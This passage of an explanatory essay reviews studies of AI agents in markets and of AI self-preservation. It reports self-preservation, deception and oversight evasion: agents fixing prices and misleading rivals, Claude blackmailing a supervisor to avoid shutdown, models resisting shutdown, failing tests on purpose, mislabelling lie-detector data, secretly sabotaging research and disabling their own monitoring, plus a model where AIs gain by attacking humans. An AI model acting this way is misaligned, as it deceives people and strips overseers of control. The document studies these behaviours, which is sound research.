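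Other work gives less support to the idea that a model has a single stable ranking of preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied statements step by step and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, and the results cast doubt on the models' coherence. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several hidden rankings explain one model's repeated choices better than one ranking does, as if people with different tastes were taking turns to answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that swapping the order of the two options left 97% of answers unchanged in one test, but that questionnaire results shift with the language of the prompt.

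Models can also choose consistently and still differ in their tastes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the models studied all preferred more to less and rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but their attitudes to risk varied nearly fourfold between model families. An economist can probably assume consistent choices within one setting. Assuming that the same ranking holds in the next setting, or that one ranking describes every AI worker, would be much riskier.

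An agent that shops or negotiates for someone also needs to know that person's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another, she should be willing to pay $100 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers broke consistency rules like this one by large amounts, so an agent could serve its owner badly even if it had no aims of its own.

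### Running a business for profit

Early tests suggested that language models would make poor profit maximisers. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which nearly all models did barely better than guessing on textbook profit problems, and the top model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 33% better than guessing on strategic reasoning. Those scores are now out of date. In a 2025 test reported in *LemonadeBench* (Vyas, 2026), models ran a simulated lemonade stand for 30 days, and the best of them made 70% of the highest possible profit.

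*CoffeeBench* (2026) tests newer models in a harder setting, where each runs a coffee roaster that trades with other simulated firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra $14,400. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, earned about a third as much. It sold about as much coffee as Sonnet, but at less than half the profit margin. Three models earned less than a simple fixed-rule program. Even Sonnet earned only about half of an optimistic estimate of the maximum possible profit, and far less when set to think less before acting. Calling these agents profit maximisers is therefore still only roughly accurate, and how accurate depends on the model and on how much thinking the owner pays for.

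The first pricing experiments used much simpler software. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had pairs of learning programs compete by setting prices. The programs received no instructions in words, only a profit figure after each round, and they gradually settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to respond to a price cut with one of their own and then return to the higher price. Hadfield and Koh point to similar evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing spread from 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only after both had adopted algorithmic pricing.

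High prices don't prove that pricing programs planned to collude. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that they collude because they explore too little. A program that does badly a few times after cutting its price may stop trying low prices, and two programs like this can get stuck charging high ones. Forcing them to explore more brings prices down.

Language models can reach high prices without that long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told each GPT-4 agent that its "TOP PRIORITY" was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". They did not ask the agents to cooperate, and the agents could not send each other messages, but pairs of them soon charged more than the competitive price. When a second version of the instruction included a reminder that undercutting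 a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Agents told to maximise profit thus arrived at high prices on their own, as the duopoly example would lead an economist to expect.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has several models compete in Vending-Bench Arena. Each runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own money. Their instruction is to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had talked its competitors into fixing prices. It had also directed them to expensive suppliers while keeping its own good ones secret, and charged a large markup to a rival that had run out of stock.

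This is good evidence that a capable model will deceive in pursuit of profit, but weak evidence that it has profit as its own goal. "Whatever it takes" comes close to permission, so the episode is a fairly clear case of the incomplete instruction discussed earlier. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) examines the more ordinary situation in which an agent has both an economic goal and rules to obey. Based on 828 cases in five economic settings, it concludes that current agents may not be ready for high-stakes economic work without supervision.

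### Competing for jobs

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents, like freelancers, decide how much to charge, which skills to learn, and how to build a good reputation. Each agent's instructions include the sentence "Your goal is to maximize total earnings by completing jobs."

Every round lists up to 16 jobs in four skills. An agent can bid on up to five of them and win up to three, or it can give up that round's income to train in one skill. Clients see each agent's reputation but not its true skill. In the main version they rank bids by

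score = reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ bid)^0.4

and then a little random noise is added. Suppose one agent has a reputation of 0.6 and bids the full budget, for a score of 0.74. A rival with a reputation of 0.5 can beat it by bidding less than about 76% of the budget.

Reputation depends on two running totals, one for good work and one for bad. After a job of quality y, between 0 and 1,

good = λ × old good + y

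bad = λ × old bad + (1 − y)

reputation = (good + W × a) ÷ (good + bad + W)

The number λ, which is below 1, makes old jobs count for less. The term a is the recent average quality of everybody's work in that skill. It gives newcomers a starting reputation, and W sets how much weight it has. If λ is 0.85, W is 1 and a is 0.5, an agent with a good total of 3 and a bad total of 2 has a reputation of 0.58. A job of quality 0.9 raises this to 0.63, while a job of quality 0.1 lowers it to 0.50.

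Chiu and colleagues ran eight language models against two fixed strategies for 100 rounds. Seven of the eight won a larger market share than either fixed strategy, though in different ways.

| Agent | Market share | Average winning bid, as a share of budget | Win rate | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 59% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 53% | 13% |
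| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| Fixed strategy that specialises | 7.1% | 91% | 34% | 21% |

The market's rules changed how the agents behaved. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut each other, and winning bids fell from 71% of the budget to 61%. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee roughly doubled clients' average benefit, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale. Both effects appeared in every variation of the market that Chiu and colleagues tried. The effect on training was weaker and depended on the details.

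The agents' strategies also depended on the prompt. When Chiu and colleagues told GPT-5 to consider its own skills, its rivals and its long-term plan before each move, it took 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5 with an ordinary step-by-step reasoning prompt. A modeller therefore can't infer an agent's business strategy from its weights alone.

In a separate run, 100 agents acted at random, with no goal, but jobs still became concentrated among a few of them because an agent with a good reputation could take many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 in a market with one skill and 0.24 in a market with 64.

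Prices fell and agents invested in their reputations, as economists would predict for freelancers. But the prompt had told the agents to maximise earnings and explained how reputation and training worked. More importantly, the agents in the main runs did no actual work. A formula set the quality of each job from the agent's skill number and some luck, so agents could not slack off. The theory of career concerns is about what stops workers from slacking off, and this simulation did not test that part.

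### Rewards, purpose and effort

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether models put more effort into work that could bring about outcomes they prefer. They worked out how seven models ranked various outcomes, such as saving a number of people of a given nationality or adopting a certain policy. They then asked the models for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the piece was selected as the best. Three AI judges compared 8,400 pairs of pieces, in which one piece was written for an outcome the model had ranked high and the other for an outcome it had ranked low. The judges did not know which outcome the model had been offered.

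| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a contest with nothing at stake. They did better when the prompt asked them to, so they were capable of better work.

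This suggests that offering a model what it says it prefers may not motivate it. But the sponsor's rewards always went to some cause in the world, never to the model, so the experiment tested impersonal goals rather than wages. A model might also doubt that a sponsor would save 1,000 people in return for an essay. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models.

The last row of the table is relevant to another assumption, that copies put full effort into any task. For the harmful outcomes, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and they excluded refusals. In the remaining replies, the models did the work but did it worse. The effect was largest for grant proposals, where the judges preferred the version written for a harmful cause only 30% of the time.

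The judges compared the quality of the work, not the quantity, so an invented example may better illustrate the possible effect on a workforce. Suppose copies complete 16% of the items on one research project but only 10% on an equally hard one whose purpose conflicts with their training. On the second project, 1,000 copies would then get as much done as 625 copies working at the first project's rate. A lower productivity figure in a growth model could account for this loss, but only if someone knew about it. A company that measured its AI workforce on the first project and used the result to predict output on the second would overestimate that output by 60%.

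A worker who does less because of what the work is for fits the assumption that copies acquire goals in training better than the assumption that they are inputs without goals or employees who want higher pay. However, the writing for harmful causes may also have been worse for reasons unrelated to effort.

### Trade without economic instructions

In the tests of pricing, vending machines and freelance work, the agents were told to make money or rewarded for doing so. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) describes 24 small simulated worlds without that instruction or reward. Each world had six agents, all running on GPT or all on DeepSeek. The agents could work, send messages, vote and give each other energy, but had no instructions about trade, fairness or strategy.

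Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and used 0.08 on every call to its model. At the average rate of about 23 calls a day, an agent that earned nothing would last about eight of the 25 days. Three cybersecurity tasks were available each day, and solving them earned an agent 14, 22 and 34 units. An agent that ran out of energy was permanently removed from the world.

Agents made 86 transfers of energy across the 12 worlds in the main experiment, though two of those worlds had none. Of the 86 transfers, 34 went to agents that did not have enough energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still there after it fell due. Some transfers were loans that the borrower soon repaid. In a world outside the main experiment, which had energy but no paid tasks, the agents talked and held elections but never gave each other anything.

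The agents elected a leader in all 12 worlds. In six of them the leader assigned the tasks, and in the other six the system assigned them at random. Letting leaders assign tasks increased inequality among the agents by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because their energy holdings diverged. It also reduced the number of days on which tasks went unassigned. One agent promised a supporter a task, won the election, and gave the tasks to others, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

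The standard instructions did include one motive, in a sentence telling the agents to survive. Removing that sentence from four worlds changed little. Letting agents carry on after their energy ran out had a larger effect. In the four worlds where Zhang and Shang did this, there was 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matched worlds. The agents still competed for tasks, making 36 promises of access and contesting 89 elections, although they no longer had any use for the energy they earned.

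That is odd behaviour for a worker who wants income. Perhaps models trained to complete tasks pursue the next task whether or not it pays, or they treated the energy figure as a score. The gifts could reflect loyalty among copies, hope of repayment, or the general helpfulness that developers train into their models. Worlds that mixed GPT with DeepSeek would help distinguish these explanations.

### What small simulated markets can and cannot show

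Simulations like these are most useful for comparing rules. A researcher can rerun the same market with open instead of sealed bids and see what changes, which is rarely possible in a real economy. Chiu and colleagues present their results as mechanisms and the direction of effects, not as forecasts of how far wages will fall.

Their market has no legal disputes, no computing bills and no private messages through which agents could collude. It is also small. Lee and colleagues argue that two or three agents negotiating prices can't produce the communities, cascades of opinion and complex market movements that appear in large populations. They also argue that nobody has yet built an AI society that combines individual goals, shared rules, autonomy and scale. The behaviour of six agents over 25 days is weak evidence of how six million would behave over ten years, particularly if owners keep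 copying the agents that earn most.

Low profits aren't always evidence about a model's goals, either. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a trading simulation, one Qwen3 model earned nothing in ten runs because it never produced a valid bid. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and do what they think the tester wants. Wang and colleagues think this matters less for their own experiment, since it is far from obvious whether a tester would want a model to prefer metaphors to sorting. The concern is stronger for a vending-machine contest, where the desired result is clear.

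The hardest problem is that the money in these markets buys nothing and disappears when the run ends. A loyal agent would try to earn more because its instructions say so, a reward-seeker because earnings resemble a training score, a schemer to look useful, and an agent that really wanted wages for the wages themselves. To identify agents that want wages, researchers would have to pay them in something that lasts, such as computing time they could use for work of their own choosing, and see whether they work harder for it when nobody has told them to earn.

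## Do AI agents protect themselves without being told to?

A copy that wants wages also has a reason to keep running. Language models sometimes protect themselves in experiments, but several causes can produce this behaviour.

Suppose an agent is halfway through translating a manual when its operator tells it to stop, and it carries on. Its prompt may contain an instruction to survive. It may be trying to finish the translation. It may be imitating human stories, in which AIs often resist shutdown. Or it may have acquired a goal of its own in training, either to keep running or to do something that requires it to keep running.

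An operator can delete an instruction to survive, and can tell a persistent agent that stopping matters more than finishing its task. A developer can retrain a model that imitates the wrong stories. It is more worrying if the model has a goal of its own, because every copy would then have a reason to resist shutdown, whatever its task or instructions.

### Two survival games from 2025

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather food. Agents lose energy every turn and die when it runs out, but the prompt does not tell them to survive. In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food in sight. Either could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had.

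GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, two Gemini models attacked in 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%. The reported percentages and spreads fit six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The result is suggestive at best, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested.

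GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt included a sentence about a "game". Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this is because its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct, but imitation explains the drop equally well. The standard prompt includes the option to "attack and kill" other agents, information about the agent's parent and descendants, and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". A model that continues such a text will naturally write about a struggle for life, and a sentence about a game changes the kind of text it is continuing. The researchers themselves trace the behaviour to the survival-minded reasoning in human writing.

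The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o complied in every trial when the path was safe, but in only 33% of trials when it crossed deadly poison. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 complied every time. This doesn't show that GPT-4o valued its survival above the task, because an agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure also expects to fail the task.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) did tell each agent that its "primary goal is to survive" for 13 rounds, which took 12.5 units of power. In the scarce version, four copies of one model started with 10 units each and shared a battery holding another 10, so all four could survive if each took 2.5 from it. They could also take power from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes, but the prompt said that doing so was forbidden and harmful to people.

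Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, while the four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used it about 31 times per run. The experiment can show whether a model will harm people in pursuit of an assigned goal, but not whether it would try to survive without being told to.

The instruction to maintain their power doesn't fully explain the Qwen copies' behavior. When each copy started with 30 units, more than twice what it needed, the group still used the grid about 20 times per run. The copies may have taken the instruction as an order to collect more power. When the researchers added a few lines to the prompt about feeling guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing, grid use fell to about 2 times per run. The copies' behavior therefore looks more like sensitivity to the prompt than a settled desire to survive.

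### Blackmail and stories about AI

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment tests placed models in fictional companies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the best-known case. Claude read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This difference doesn't rule out imitation. We might expect a model that was only playing a part to do so most freely when nothing was at stake, but a character in a thriller believes the danger is real, so a model imitating one could also use blackmail more when it says the situation is real. The comparison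 also wasn't controlled, because the runs were grouped by what the model itself said.

Anthropic later concluded that imitation was a large part of the cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not cover agents that use tools. In an unfamiliar situation, Claude fell back on what it had learned from human writing. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

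Two experiments support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which presumably weakened the link to its safety training. In the other, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The documents and stories could also have improved the model's values, so imitation may not be the whole explanation. Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. If the model had only been copying what AI characters do, the two sets of examples should have worked about equally well.

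### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, but fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above all other instructions.

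Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models had been given conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
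|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have finished the problems | 100% |

The last two rows are good evidence for persistence. An agent that wanted to survive should resist being wiped more than an ordinary shutdown, and it should still resist after finishing its work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions.

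A critic replied in the comments that persistence is what safety researchers worry about. The critic argued that the model had worked out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal and had acted on that, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. On this view, a clear order merely outweighed the model's reasoning. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that protecting one assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay alive.

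The difference matters less as tasks get longer. An agent given ten maths problems will soon finish, but running a company has no set end point, so persistence alone could give an agent with that task a permanent reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that Palisade studied one harmless task, that most of the resistance to clear orders came from a single model, and that this resistance stopped when the orders were clearer still. He concludes that the tests give little reason to fear catastrophe. That seems right for a single agent, but even if an agent never resisted in 1,000 runs, some of its million copies might.

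### What newer models do

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of coding work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models and gave the agents a way to check that a request came from the operator. Overall, agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not exceed 0.3% on any set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one.

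Many of the agents that carried on gave no reason. The others mostly said the request looked suspicious or the task came first. Such suspicion can be sensible, and it isn't self-protection. In a version without the check, Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in files the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, whereas Fable 5 obeyed one. But Fable 5 also ignored 23% of genuine requests on one set of tasks when it couldn't check them.

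Suspicion doesn't explain every case, since some agents confirmed the request was genuine and still carried on. Kimi K3, for instance, postponed a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

*SurvAIval* found much higher rates because it asked agents to make decisions about themselves, such as whether to report their own faults or hand over to a replacement. Zhang and colleagues counted self-preservation in 26% of 6,944 runs across 15 models, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their definition is broad enough to include an agent that objects and then complies, and one that hands the decision back to the user, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its self-preservation cases. Still, in 70% of all self-preservation cases, the step the user needed never happened.

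The study's most useful results come from pairs of scenarios in which the agent faced the same decision but the consequences differed.

| What the agent did | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a knowledge test on purpose | A high score leads to its deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Mislabelled data for training a lie detector | The detector will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
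| Kept its memory when asked to delete it | The memory holds a clinic's only notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Shielded a service from a cost cut | The service is an ordinary tool: 64% | The service is the agent: 51% |

The first two rows show that some agents act differently when their own future is at stake. The other two show that much apparent self-protection has another purpose. Agents kept their memories mainly when a clinic needed the notes, and they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as they protected themselves.

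Other changes to the scenarios also separated two motives. When agents faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. When someone else could reliably do the work, the share citing the task halved and the share citing their own fate didn't change. Persistence at the task and concern for the agent's own future therefore seem to be partly separate causes of resistance.

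However, the reasons agents gave are only a rough guide to why they acted. In 35 runs, the private reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was mainly about its own survival, but the model told the user so in only 17.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote scenarios so that the consequences sounded disastrous. The share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the needed step fell from 24% to about 18%. This is some evidence against the idea that models were copying thrillers, because more drama should then have produced more resistance. However, a looming disaster may also have given agents a better reason to cooperate.

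Some agents resist tasks for reasons other than survival. In Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, models worked on a fictional research project that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

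Nobody had told Gemini to protect other models' ability to report on themselves, so this looks like a goal of its own. But Gemini may partly have been imitating its past behavior, because the project's files included a record of its earlier objections to the research.

In October 2026 OpenAI described two similar cases, in which its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence could explain why an agent removes whatever seems to stand in its way, but it explains less well why one of the agents gave a false denial afterwards, unless that agent had also learned to make its work look acceptable.

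### Agents that must earn their keep

An agent can also behave as if it wants to survive because its business depends on it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider AI systems that pay for their own computing and need no human sponsor. Such an agent can keep going if

expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

over some period, such as a week. Suppose an agent earns $200 a week and costs $170 to run. It can save $30 a week, and if a second copy costs $300 to set up, it can afford one after ten weeks. If its revenue falls to $150, it loses $20 a week and shuts down when its savings run out.

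Qu and colleagues assume that the developer chooses the agent's goal, which might be long-term survival or steady revenue. A goal of survival is an instruction to survive, like the one in Mohammadi and Yavari's game. With a goal of revenue, the agent has to survive to keep earning, and the task never finishes. Neither goal requires the agent to have acquired a wish to live during training.

As in the models of replication, competition would strengthen the effect, because only agents that cover their costs can pay for copies of themselves. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent under this pressure might drift into illegal work if that work pays better.

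If all the copies share one account with the developer, the developer keeps some control because it can stop them by withdrawing the funds. It loses that power if each copy keeps its own earnings. Under an intermediate arrangement, copies keep what they need and pay the developer part of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the arrangements that pay them, at least at first. They report that no fully self-sufficient agents existed in April 2026, though people had built partial versions.

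### How to tell the four sources apart

Each source predicts a different response when researchers change the situation.

| Change | Instruction to survive | Persistence | Imitation of stories | Goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any instruction to survive | Resistance stops | No change | No change | No change |
| Ask for shutdown after the task is finished | No change | Resistance stops | Little change | No change |
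| Describe the shutdown as dull routine | No change | No change | Resistance weakens | No change |
| Retrain the model on stories in which AI accepts shutdown | Little change | Little change | Resistance weakens | May not change |

Most experiments so far have made one or two of these changes. A better experiment would make all four, separately and together, with the same model and the same shutdown. If the agent still resisted when it had no instruction to survive, no unfinished work and no dramatic story to act out, the most likely explanation would be that it had a goal of its own. The researchers would also have to make sure nobody else depended on the agent, because of results like the one with the clinic's notes.

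Compliance with the shutdown would be harder to interpret. An agent with no wish to survive would accept it, but so might a schemer that suspected a test and expected the company to keep using its model. Researchers therefore need to know whether their tests can detect a goal that an agent actually has.

Researchers could check whether a test detects a self-preservation motive by trying it on models trained to have one. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. One of these models, playing a university help-desk assistant, argued clearly for its own survival but did not refuse or deceive anyone. For comparison, the researchers also wrote training answers that removed the model's personal stake but still recommended keeping it because of the practical losses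 that shutdown would cause. An agent that talks only about unfinished work could therefore be motivated by its own survival or by the work itself. If a test can't distinguish these two kinds of model when researchers already know which is which, it won't reveal an ordinary model's motive.

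## Can markets and law contain AI agents whatever they want?

If researchers can't be sure what an AI agent wants, society may have to rely on institutions that work without that knowledge. Markets and courts already work this way for people. A shopkeeper doesn't need to know a customer's values, only that the customer will pay or face consequences. Economists and AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether the same institutions could constrain AI agents.

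### The 2008 dispute

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on Hanson's blog in late 2008, and their posts were later collected in the e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous. He thought the important question was what happens when someone opens the boxes and redesigns the minds inside. He also thought that human economies depend on evolved habits of cooperation, and that if people were truly selfish, the economy would collapse or need vastly more policing.

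Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, replied that critics usually make the opposite complaint, that economists put too little humanity into their models. The agents in simple economic models are selfish, live forever and never make mistakes, so economists can hardly tell whether these agents are AIs or humans. Hanson argued that economics already explains how selfish creatures cooperate, and that they might need somewhat more policing, but not vastly more.

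Each side is partly right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent gains 100 by cheating on a deal and is fined 500 if caught. A purely selfish agent cheats unless its chance of getting caught is above 20%. If conscience keeps most people honest, inspectors might need to check only 2% of deals, so a selfish population would require ten times as many checks. But a fine of just over 5,000 would deter selfish agents even if inspectors still checked only 2% of deals.

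That supports Hanson, as long as every agent has 5,000 to lose and somebody honest collects the fine. A cheat who faces a fine of 5,000 would pay an inspector almost that much to ignore the cheating. If everyone were wholly selfish, the inspectors and the judges above them would consider taking the bribe.

Hanson's list of standard simplifications includes agents who "perfectly enforce every deal". He points out that economists drop this assumption when they have a reason to, but the dispute is largely about whether anyone could enforce deals against advanced AI. One reader commented that relying on humans' property rights to last among superintelligent beings "seems like science fiction". Hanson suggested, though, that AIs might make believable promises more easily than people, because they could show others the inner workings of their minds.

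### The First Welfare Theorem

The First Welfare Theorem is the best-known mathematical result about markets of selfish agents. According to the theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. Ely and Szentes point out that it holds even for "wildly mis-aligned and self-interested agents".

To prove this, suppose some other way of dividing up the goods would make one agent better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that agent's new bundle must cost more than the agent's income, or the agent would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their income. All the new bundles together would then cost more than everything in the economy is worth, which is impossible. The same reasoning works with production because firms already make the most valuable output they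 can.

The proof doesn't require goodwill, but it does require four other conditions. No agent can be large enough to influence prices. Everything that matters to anyone must have a market, so a factory has to pay to pollute a river. Buyers must know what they are buying, and Ely and Szentes's machine economy is inefficient when they don't. Every agent must always want a little more of something.

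Above all, the theorem assumes that property rights are enforced, so agents must pay for what they take. An AI that can seize a farm doesn't have to keep its spending within its income, and the first step of the proof then fails. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether powerful AIs would respect property rights.

Efficiency is also a weak guarantee. If an AI owned everything and people owned nothing, the outcome would still be efficient, because giving a person even a loaf of bread would leave the AI with less.

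### How rights could make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask when AIs would have any reason to respect property. Salib is the law professor who argued that AIs would fear their successors, and Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They model a game between humans and AIs whose goals differ.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner gains by shutting it down or retraining it. The owner gets that gain, but everyone else bears much of the risk that the AI fights back. The AI can't pursue its goal after retraining, so it has a reason to disable humans first. In the model, each side can either try to disable the other permanently or leave it alone. The sizes of the payoffs are arbitrary, and the result depends mainly on their order.

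| Before rights | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, AIs do better by attacking whatever humans do. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans hold back. Humans also do better by attacking in both cases, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back. Threats of punishment don't help, because the AIs already expect people to shut them down.

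A legal right not to be deleted might prevent conflict, but only if there is enough to divide between humans and AIs. In one version, humans still make the AIs work for them but treat them better, so that AIs get 1,500 and humans 3,500. AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Both can be satisfied only if the total is more than 4,000. Here it is 5,000, the value of a one-sided attack. If that value were 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. Every unit the AIs gain also comes from humans, so the AIs have reason to doubt that humans will honour the right for long.

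Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI agents the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Suppose a trade is worth 3 to each side if both keep their word. Without courts, each does better by cheating, so they don't trade. If courts make cheats pay damages, both sides keep their word. One trade gains each side far less than the 5,000 from an attack, but trade can continue indefinitely unless an attack ends it, and after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001.

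| After rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein's argument instead relies on small deals that ordinary courts can handle, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. They would not give AIs rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to reproduce, because these rights could quickly upset the balance of power.

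### How much trust and patience peace requires

Rights don't rule out war even in this model. A side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Let V be the total value of future trade to each side, and p the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice if

p × V > p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

which simplifies to p > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000).

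| Trades each side expects | Value of trade | How sure each side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |

With 1,667 trades, peace is the better choice only for a side that is almost certain of the other's intentions. Salib and Goldstein expect many more trades than that, and they think that granting the rights would signal that humans meant to cooperate.

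They leave out discounting, and suggest that including it would only increase the number of trades needed. That is true only for fairly patient agents. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. To reach 5,000, the discount per trade has to be below 0.06%. An AI easily meets that condition if millions of trades take place every day and it cares about next year, but cannot meet it if it cares only about its next thousand trades.

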